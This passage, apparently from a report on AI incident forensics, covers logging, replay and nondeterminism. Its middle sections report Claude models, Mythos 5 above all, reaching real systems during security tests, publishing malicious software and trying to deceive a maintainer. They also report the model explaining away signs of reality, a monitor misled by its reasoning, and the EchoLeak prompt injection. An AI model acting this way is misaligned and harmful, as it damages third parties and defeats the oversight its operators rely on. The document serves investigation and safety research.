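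Some failures happen only after two bad steps. For example, an agent might delete a live database only if it mistakes the database for a test copy and then skips the confirmation. Correcting either step prevents the deletion, so each seems fully responsible and the blame adds up to 200%. Shah divides the blame using Shapley values, the method SHAP uses to divide a model's output among its inputs. In an artificial case with two bad steps and an irrelevant third step, the bad steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant one received almost nothing.

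The four-step chain is one author's analysis of a constructed example whose right answer was known beforehand. Mahale planned an experiment on a working system but did not have one. A real agent may take hundreds of steps, and nobody can look up the true weights afterwards. The example still shows that two reasonable methods can disagree about the same run, and that one of them requires information about chance that few logs contain.

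### What the record must hold

Each rerun of the loan agent needed something from the original run. Mahale turns those needs into a specification for records, and most of it follows from the loan example.

| What the record must hold | What the investigator needs it for |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps, and which earlier output each one used | Holding the earlier steps fixed |
| The full input and output of every step | Replacing one output with another |
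| The source of every random choice | Reusing the original luck |
| The exact model version and the software and hardware that ran it | Testing the system that acted |
| What each tool read from outside, and when | Keeping the rest of the world the same |
| Whether each tool's action is safe to repeat | Not sending a real payment twice |

According to Mahale, ordinary monitoring tools mostly save the sequence of steps but not the information needed to rerun them. Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't list this information for most high-risk systems. The random choices are the easiest part to overlook. If the software takes random numbers from one long sequence, changing an early step can change how many it uses, which gives every later step different numbers. To prevent this, each choice must come from a recorded key that depends only on the run, the step and the number of the rerun. Engineers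 can build this in with almost no effort, but they have to do it before an incident.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a snapshot can easily miss such a detail. They saved and restored 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. A fixed program replaced the agent, so no language model added randomness. Restored copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it too removed every difference. An investigator should therefore compare a replay with the original record, because two replays can agree and both be wrong. Comparing only the final results isn't enough, because in this experiment they matched even when the runs differed.

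The evidence also has to cover more than the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as a chain of causes that runs from training and design, through the circumstances of use, to the agent's own error. It recommends that developers keep the standing instructions given to the model, logs from the software around it, a history of changes, and the state of each tool before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Its example is EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email make Microsoft's 365 Copilot reveal private data. The public notices described the attack, but without the logs, outsiders couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise that the hidden commands were untrustworthy or had recognised this and obeyed them anyway.

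Such records would hold far more personal data than a list of scores. Mahale wants providers to keep them for ten years, the same period as for the technical documentation, but concedes that the specification doesn't cover how this fits with data protection law.

### What each investigator can reach

Even a perfect record helps only people who can access it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for investigators. White-box access includes the weights and the training data. Grey-box access includes logs, prompts and other material from the system in use, but not the model's internals. Black-box access includes only inputs and outputs.

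They illustrate this with an invented financial advice firm that uses an agent built by another company. Over several weeks the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have planted bad examples in the training data, corrupted the documents the agent looks up, or hidden instructions in its input. The cause could also be a model update or a weakness in the payment checks.

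| Investigator | Access | What they can find | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | White-box | The behaviour traces to poisoned training examples | High |
| The advice firm | Grey-box | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the payment checks ran as configured | Medium |
| A regulator | Black-box | The agent gives harmful advice systematically, for unknown reasons | Low |

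The grades are part of the story, and nobody has measured them. "High" also looks generous for the provider, because techniques that trace behaviour back to training examples are often approximate, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge, and the direct counterfactual test, retraining the model without the poisoned examples, can be very expensive. The provider also has an interest in the answer, so a regulator who has to rely on its account would want some way to check it.

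Some causal questions can be answered without the weights. If the regulator had the original conversations and could query the same version of the agent, she could remove the suspect document or a client's message and see whether the bad advice stopped. In the example she can't, because the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact version, settings and retrieved documents used to produce it. Without that link, she can't be sure she is testing the system that gave the advice.

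Investigators also have to work quickly, because some evidence lasts for milliseconds and some for years. Computer forensics has long had an order of volatility, a rule for collecting the most short-lived evidence first. The version that Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose for AI systems has nine layers, from the most fleeting to the most durable:

1. the memory of the chips running the model, including its activations;
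2. the complete text that the model received;
3. messages in transit to and from tools;
4. the working memory of the surrounding software;
5. logs of requests and responses;
6. the store of documents that the system looks things up in;
7. saved records of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory;
8. the weights;
9. the training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

The first few layers usually survive only if someone arranged to record them before the incident. The last two survive well, but the provider generally holds them, so the firm that first notices the harm often can't get the evidence that would best explain it. The scheme is a proposal that nobody has yet tested on a body of real investigations.

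Losing the first layer may matter less than its place on the list suggests, because investigators can recompute the activations, at least approximately, from the complete input text and the exact weights. On the first day, the advice firm should save that text, the logs and a copy of the document store, and ask the provider in writing to keep the weights of the version that gave the advice.

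## A reconstruction in practice: Claude models in misconfigured security tests

Anthropic investigated four incidents involving its own models in 2026, with access to the transcripts, written reasoning, weights and training history. The investigation is probably the most detailed public attempt to find out why a language model acted as it did.

Each incident happened in a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which a model must find secret data on a target machine. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, built by an outside company, left the connection open. Claude models then entered other organisations' real systems, and one, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on outside machines. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

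All of this happened in laboratory tests. The published accounts are voluntary disclosures, not incident reports under the AI Act. The same is true of the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents.

### An explanation withdrawn

Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July, six days after finding three of the incidents. It attributed them to the models mistaking real systems for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably", because the prompt had told them they were offline. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and an alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways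 its developer doesn't want.

Anthropic also compared the three models. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic thought this might mean that more advanced models respond better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three cases.

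A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote of motivated reasoning and recklessness, but still listed as an open question whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. In the full assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, the company conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only evidence was what Claude had said it believed. It now identified two failures in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could hurt someone).

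The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. Closing the internet connection is enough if the models made an honest and reasonable mistake. But if Mythos 5 tends to explain away evidence that would keep it from finishing a task, it could do the same wherever someone has deliberately given it internet access.

### Reading the written reasoning

Anthropic relied mainly on reading what the models wrote before each action. Over a run of 1,881 actions, Mythos 5 mostly called its surroundings a simulation. Early on, it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. When outside security scanners installed the software, the model took them for scripted actors. In five places, it responded to a sign that its surroundings were real by noting that its next step would work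 either way, though none of those steps was itself harmful.

A model may not write down everything that influences it, so for comparison the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only three results, about 1%, that way. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the other 27%. Excluding that 27% raises the share it judged real to only 1.5%.

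Some gap between the two figures is reasonable, because the copies hadn't read the prompt. Suppose a reader of the prompt is 99% sure of being in a simulation, then finds a clue that is four times as likely on the real internet. The odds of a simulation fall from 99:1 to about 25:1, so dismissing one clue is fair. After four independent clues of that strength, the odds are 99:256, and the real internet is more likely. The clues in the run weren't independent, since an elaborate simulation would fake many of them together, but Mythos 5 never tested that possibility systematically.

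The written reasoning could also mislead a monitor. Anthropic used a language model to check the transcripts afterwards for dangerous conduct. This monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the reasoning, and about 50% when it was given only the user's messages, the actions and their results. For the research model, it flagged actions only when it was given the reasoning, perhaps because the harm was hard to recognise from the actions alone. An investigator who has both kinds of record should therefore read the actions once without the reasoning and once with it.

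### Questioning the model

The researchers also cut the transcripts off at many points, inserted a question from a human and let the model answer. This simulates an interruption that never took place.

Shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 accepted in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the share had dropped to about 15%, and later it was close to zero. It jumped back to about 40% after a compaction, in which the software replaces a long transcript with a summary to save space. Because a compaction adds no evidence about the outside world, the jump suggests that the answers depended partly on how much of the model's own earlier text was in its input.

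When the researchers promised that no operator would read the answer, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

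Anthropic concludes that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed. That is slightly too strong, because an honest speaker can correct a careless estimate. But the researchers' question contained no new evidence of a simulation, so the correction had no basis.

The answers also changed with the wording of the question, which Anthropic considers the method's most serious limitation. Replies to a general "What's going on?" often differed from replies to a pointed question about the internet. In 89% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said that its target was a real company, and in 75% it said that it had permission to access the system. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that it had none. Because the question was leading, these answers may reflect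 its wording as much as anything the model had assumed during the run.

### Rerunning an edited record

Anthropic used resampling, which doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. It took a transcript up to a chosen action, edited the text, let the model continue from there many times, and had another language model count how often the first model took that action.

At action 67, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the researchers added signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificates. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In another version, they added one line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. In those replays, the model never published the software by the original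 route, although in 22% it searched for a simulated way to do so.

Mythos 5 probably wasn't completely indifferent to whether its target was real, since the plain statement changed its behavior. Certainty that it was in a simulation probably doesn't explain its actions either, because it expressed doubts in 88% of replays and they didn't make it act less often. The model seems to have continued as long as there was any room to argue that the target wasn't real. That fits the charge of recklessness, which doesn't require knowing that the target is real. For example, an engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a database is live shouldn't delete it.

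However, the doubts may have been shallow. At the end of each replay, the researchers asked whether the actions might affect real people or systems. The share of answers saying they might rose only from 10% to 17% when there were signs that the environment was real, and the error bars overlap.

The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7, which had already identified its target as real. For Mythos 5, "continued" in the table means acting outside the test environment; for Opus 4.7, it means any contact with the real target, including reading public pages.

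| Model | Change to the record | Replays that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the machine is live | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's message forbidding access | 0% |

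A missing permission changed what Opus 4.7 did, while more proof that the situation was real did not. A reader of the two transcripts could have guessed this, and the replays confirmed it.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 was continuing mainly because it had already started. Without a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task, no replay stopped. When the record ended with such a reminder, 90% of replays stopped. The figure fell to 55% when one more turn followed the reminder, 45% with two and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. But the turns after the reminder presumably come from the original run, which had no reminder. The edited record would then show a model that has already ignored the instruction, which may encourage it to do so again.

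Replays also made the research model's decision to stop, the most hopeful part of the July account, look less typical. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company and gave it up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions in about 43% of runs and within 200 in about 68%. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

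The rate fell to zero when the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and rose to 100% when they inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that the company was real. A neutral sentence in the same place gave 14%, so inserting any text may have had some effect. Anthropic acknowledges that neither the inserted text nor the simulated responses of the outside world can fully reproduce the original conditions. The unedited part of the record already contains misconduct, which the model may simply continue.

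### Reading the activations

Anthropic used two tools to check whether Mythos 5's internal activity matched its text. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary English, but it can confabulate, producing a fluent description of something that isn't there.

The template lens, or T-lens, is simpler. Software averages the activations that occur just before a particular word, such as "perhaps", across a large body of text. It then measures how closely an activation from the run resembles that average. The resulting score covers one word at a time and does not show what the model might be uncertain about.

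The T-lens showed signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model's text called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions contained a signal that it was real. The text around those points contained no such doubts. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same signal appears when the environment really is simulated.

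The researchers also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless. For 103 of them, or 4%, the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the autoencoder may only have described the text. For the research model, the researchers did have a comparison. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which that model went on with its task, and they found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model chose to stop.

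Anthropic calls the evidence from both tools weak and inconclusive. It trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them, even though they are the methods that depend on the model's honesty. Nearly all the percentages come from outputs sorted by language models, and people checked only some of the sorting. Grading errors affect comparisons between edited and unedited replays least, because a grader that is slightly too strict is equally strict with both.

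### The search for a cause in training

Even a complete account of the run would not explain why Mythos 5 reasoned this way. Anthropic searched the model's training data and found no single root cause.

It did find related behaviour. Much of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. In about 0.025% of these attempts, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it by saying, correctly, that the website or program was only simulated. This might have taught the model to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure, but the behaviour became rarer as training went on, which is hard to explain if the rewards encouraged it.

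A better lead came from exercises that Anthropic had left out of the released model's training. Each exercise sets a task that is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of the exercises and another without them, and released the second because its staff found it more usable. Later it took a mid-training copy of the model and trained it further with a larger set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

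This comparison is close to the retraining test that is usually too expensive for investigators to run, because both models developed from the same starting point. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. But the scores come from 12 simulated scenarios, each run five times. They show that the exercises reduce biased reasoning in tests of this kind, but not whether the exercises would have prevented the incident.

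### The incident that the first search missed

In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs with the help of AI agents, but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

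Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic hasn't studied the fourth in as much depth as the rest, partly because it involves an older model with different training. That model tried to give up when it lost its target, but another fault in the test prevented it from ending the task.

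The transcript of the fourth incident had existed since January, but no one had noticed what was in it. None of the victims had raised the alarm either, and in July the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached said they hadn't detected the activity. If Anthropic had deleted its records after six months, the minimum retention period in Article 19 of the AI Act, the transcript would have been gone before the August search.

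### The British investigation

A second case soon showed that the problem could occur without a connection left open by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in a July 2026 security test. According to its *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

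Security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. No monitor had been watching the test itself. In its first report, the institute said it couldn't yet be certain when the model had understood that its actions were real.

In the October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model received after a compaction. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation.

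With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

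This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain sentence stopped the model from taking the original route. The position of the warning may explain the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest result the model had received, while the British researchers put theirs in a long summary of earlier work, where other passages suggested the opposite. The scope reminder also became much less effective within three turns. But the two teams used different transcripts and tasks, so nobody can be sure that position is the explanation.

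Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. One was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file is not evidence either way. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern may partly reflect which arguments are easier to notice, since the maintainer was real and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easier to overlook. The comparison between models is stronger evidence. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason.

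The researchers attribute the behaviour to a drive to complete tasks. They call their evidence for a cause in training relatively indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. They also had no independent way to verify the model's reasoning and answers. They left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often.

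### Independent review

Anthropic was investigating its own product, so it has given METR access to the transcripts and allowed staff to share confidential information with METR, for an initial eight weeks that both sides can extend. The UK institute is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published a report on either case.

METR's other work at Anthropic shows that the terms of access affect both what reviewers can see and what they can publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's research, was based on much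 deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, but readers can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, The Decoder reports. METR wants the researchers to look for the underlying "motives" and how training and conditions of use produced them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for such follow-up work, which it calls model forensics, because a harmful act alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned, and when researchers have looked into alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. In the Claude case, by contrast, the benign explanation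 came first and further work weakened it.

### How far logs alone would have gone

The table covers a hypothetical case in which an outside authority received only the logs of the Mythos 5 run. It distinguishes a log of inputs, actions and results from one that also contains the model's written reasoning.

| Finding | Log of actions | Log with reasoning | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reached real systems, and when | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
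| It called those systems simulated | No | Yes | Nothing |
| It explained away signs of reality | No | Partly | Queries to the same model, for the 79% |
| Signs of reality didn't change its actions | No | No | Replays of an edited record |
| A scope reminder lost force within three turns | No | No | Replays of an edited record |
| It may have had doubts that it didn't write down | No | No | The activations |
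| Training exercises reduced its biased reasoning | No | No | Intermediate versions of the model and the means to train them further |

The authority could have established the harm from the model's actions alone, and the open connection if it also had the test's settings. That might be enough to find that the operator had failed to secure the test, whatever the model's reasons. If the authority also had the model's reasoning, it would have been in roughly the same position as Anthropic on 30 July and might have reached the same conclusion. A slower, more suspicious reading of the transcript would have helped, since the transcript includes the model's early remark about a real attack and its comments that a step would work either way.

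The next two findings require running the same version of the model from a chosen point in the record. The UK institute, an outsider, could do this without holding the weights because it had its own transcripts, the model's complete reasoning, continued access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic's cooperation. An authority without those arrangements couldn't have repeated the work. For the unreleased research model, that authority would have had to ask Anthropic to run every replay.

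## Why the same model may act differently when a scenario is run again

When Anthropic replayed the unedited Mythos 5 transcript from action 67, the model acted outside the test environment in only about 45% of the replays. The weights and the starting text were the same every time. Replays can still differ because of randomness in how the model chooses words, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, and differences in what the model reads while it works.

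The loan and triage programs avoid most of this variation because they calculate a score without sampling, which makes them easier to rerun than language models and agents. With the same weights and inputs, the refused applicant will get 0.401 again, though digits far after the decimal point may differ.

### The random choice of words

Suppose a company has told an agent to deal with inactive customer accounts. The agent has looked at the list, and the next word it writes will determine what it does. The model gives three candidates these probabilities:

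| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| archive | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| delete | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| ask | 10% | 2% | 0% |

The software lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the option whose portion contains the number. At temperature 1, "archive" covers 0 to 0.60, "delete" covers 0.60 to 0.90, and "ask" covers the rest. If the number is 0.72, the model deletes the accounts. At temperature 0.5, "archive" covers 0 to 0.78, so with the same number the model archives them.

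The software calculates its random draws from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. An investigator who has the seed, the temperature and the same probabilities can therefore recover the agent's choice. But a server may be drawing numbers for many customers at once, and if they share one sequence, another customer's request can take the number that the agent would have received. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by giving each request its own sequence.

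Small chances add up over a long run. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a harmful action at each of 500 steps, about 39% of its runs ($1 - 0.999^{500}$) will include at least one harmful action.

### Rounding, and other people's requests

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable word, so chance should play no part. In practice the output can still change, because of how computers add. On an ordinary computer,

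$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, \qquad 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.$$

The computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Language models usually use far fewer digits than the computer could keep, which makes the rounding coarser. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them one at a time, each 100.4 rounds back to 100, and the total is 100. If it adds them in pairs, the first pair rounds to 100 and the second makes 0.8, so the total rounds to 101.

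The order in which a server adds up the numbers for one request can depend on how busy it is, because it processes many requests together in a batch. Zhao and colleagues describe a chip with two processors. If only one request is waiting, the software splits its sum between the processors and adds the two partial results at the end. With four requests, each processor gets whole sums and adds them from start to finish.

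*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the variation in a language model's answers to other customers' requests on the same server, which differ from run to run. It rejects the explanation engineers had often given, that processors finish in an unpredictable order. A chip that repeats the same multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same result each time, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives the same answers.

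In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) traced truly random results to a routine for compressed weights that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Otherwise the results were repeatable. Changing the text of the other requests in the batch never affected the output, but changing the number of requests often did.

### From the last digit to a different act

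A rounding difference usually has no visible effect, but it can change which word the model picks when two words are almost tied. If "archive" leads "delete" by 0.0001 and a busier server shifts the scores by 0.0002 in favor of "delete", the agent deletes the accounts even at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, a rounding difference can also change the word when the random draw falls very close to a boundary, such as 0.60 in the example.

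Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern between requests run alone and the same requests run on a busy server. Often hundreds of tokens matched, but the texts diverged quickly after the first difference.

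A model's wording can change between runs without changing the outcome. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 maths problems at three levels of server load, all at temperature 0. For one model, the load changed the text of 790 solutions but only 33 final answers. For the other, it changed 484 texts and 16 answers. However, many different solutions can lead to a maths problem's one right answer, while an agent that has deleted the accounts can't reach the same result another way.

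### The price of repeatable arithmetic

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is batch-invariant arithmetic, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests there are. With it, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. However, the method is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after some improvements.

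Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a repeatable mode using this idea for SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. vLLM's *batch invariance* describes a similar option, mainly for debugging, testing and training, in another widely used program.

But in January 2026 Gond and colleagues found that when one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang switched the whole batch to the slower arithmetic, and output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. They thought this slowdown might be why companies used the method largely for debugging and verification. Their own system generates text at full speed, rechecks it in blocks of fixed size, and rolls back if the two versions differ. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast arithmetic and pad each batch with dummy entries so that its size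 stays the same while the model is generating text.

Repeatable operation has since become much faster. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese open model, describes batch-invariant arithmetic throughout, with "minimal performance overhead". In November 2026 Xin and colleagues reported that their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal operation, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into SGLang and vLLM. The method also worked with sampling. At temperature 1 with fixed seeds, three models each reproduced all 512 texts exactly, even though the researchers changed the other requests in the batch.

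So speed is no longer a strong reason for a provider to run a high-risk agent in a way that nobody can repeat. But batch-invariant arithmetic guarantees repeatable results only within one fixed set-up, and the provider must have turned it on before the incident. Turning it on afterwards makes the reruns agree with each other, but not necessarily with the original. For example, an investigator looking into one of the 8 "New York City" texts could turn it on and get "Queens" every time.

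### Recording enough to repeat the arithmetic

A provider can also leave its servers as they are and record what affected the rounding. Cankaya found that ordinary serving software, without the randomly ordered routine, gives exactly repeatable results if the investigator knows five things:

- the model of chip;
- the exact weights, in the compressed or uncompressed form in use;
- how the provider divided the work among several chips;
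- the versions of all the software;
- the batch size each time the network ran.

The first four items on Cankaya's list rarely change. The batch size adds one whole number to the record for each run of the network. Some servers read new requests and write answers in the same batch, in which case the record must also include the lengths of the requests. The list covers only the arithmetic, so an agent's log also needs the temperature and the seed. Mahale similarly says of replay tools that temperature 0 with a fixed seed isn't enough.

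The investigator doesn't need the original chip, since other chips of the same model gave identical results. If that chip has been discontinued, the investigator might still be able to reproduce its results. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and it matched them exactly in tests on a small language model. Using the same software version matters more, since one major update to a mathematics library changed the model's internal numbers by 1 to 5%.

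A company that rents a model as an online service usually can't see the batch size or the chip, so it would have to ask the provider.

### What the model reads while it works

Changes in an agent's surroundings can affect its behavior more than rounding differences do. Suppose the agent deleted customer accounts on Monday, and on Tuesday an employee put a note in the shared folder saying that nobody may delete customer records before the audit. If the investigator reruns the agent on Wednesday, it finds the note and archives the accounts instead, even though the model is no safer than it was on Monday.

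Search results, prices and databases change in the same way. The hidden instructions that a service places before the user's text can also change. They may contain the date, the user's location or company rules, and the company may edit them without telling anyone. Some services also have a router, a program that sends easy requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to a better model, so the same product name can cover two sets of weights.

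*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines two further sources of variation, ambiguous instructions and changing plans. For example, "Deal with the inactive accounts" could mean archiving them or deleting them. If the model gives both readings about the same probability, a random draw decides between them. A clearer instruction would reduce this variation.

The investigator can keep the agent's surroundings the same by giving it the saved results from Monday instead of access to the live tools. This works as long as the agent repeats its original steps. If it opens a file that it didn't open on Monday, there is no saved result to return, and somebody has to restore the old folder or invent a plausible answer.

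### Exact and statistical replay

An exact replay reproduces the original run token by token. It needs the weights, the seed, the recorded surroundings, and either batch-invariant arithmetic from the start or Cankaya's five items. If the output matches over thousands of tokens, the investigator can be confident that she has the right version and nobody has altered the record. She can then change one thing and see what happens. But repeating an exact replay always gives the same run, so it can't show whether the deletion was typical or rare.

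A statistical replay runs the scenario many times with fresh random draws and counts the outcomes. It requires the same weights and a similar environment, but not the original seed or batch sizes. Anthropic's 45% figure came from a statistical replay.

A single new run is little evidence of how an agent behaves. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), each model repeated 50 tasks under the same conditions, and results varied on 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model. On a larger set of 87 tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Even when the result is the same, the agent may have taken different steps to reach it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that this makes it harder to audit whether the agent followed the rules.

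The same variation complicates tests in which the investigator edits the record. If the agent deletes the accounts in 30 of 100 unedited replays and in 24 of 100 edited ones, the edit may have had no effect. Mahale wants investigators to replay the unedited record first, measure how much the results vary without any edit, and report no effect smaller than that variation.

### How many reruns are enough

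If a model acts harmfully in a share $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the act at least once in $n$ reruns is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 3\%$ and a 95% chance, $0.97^n$ must be no more than 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.97} \approx 98.4,$$

which means 99 reruns. (Cankaya uses the same formula to work out how many records an inspector should check to catch a false one.)

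| Share of runs with the harmful act | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it | Reruns for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 3% | 99 | 152 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Repeating a long agent run 99 times can take a lot of computation. Starting each rerun from a recorded point shortly before the act takes less. Suppose the agent reaches the choice between archiving and deleting in 10% of runs, and deletes in 30% of those. The overall deletion rate is then 3%, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion requires 99 full runs, but only nine reruns from that choice. However, the nine reruns don't show how often the agent reaches the choice in the first place.

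### When the act doesn't happen again

A provider may report that it ran the scenario ten times and the model behaved well every time. But a model that misbehaves in 3% of runs would still pass all ten about 74% of the time, so the report is very weak evidence that the model won't misbehave in that scenario.

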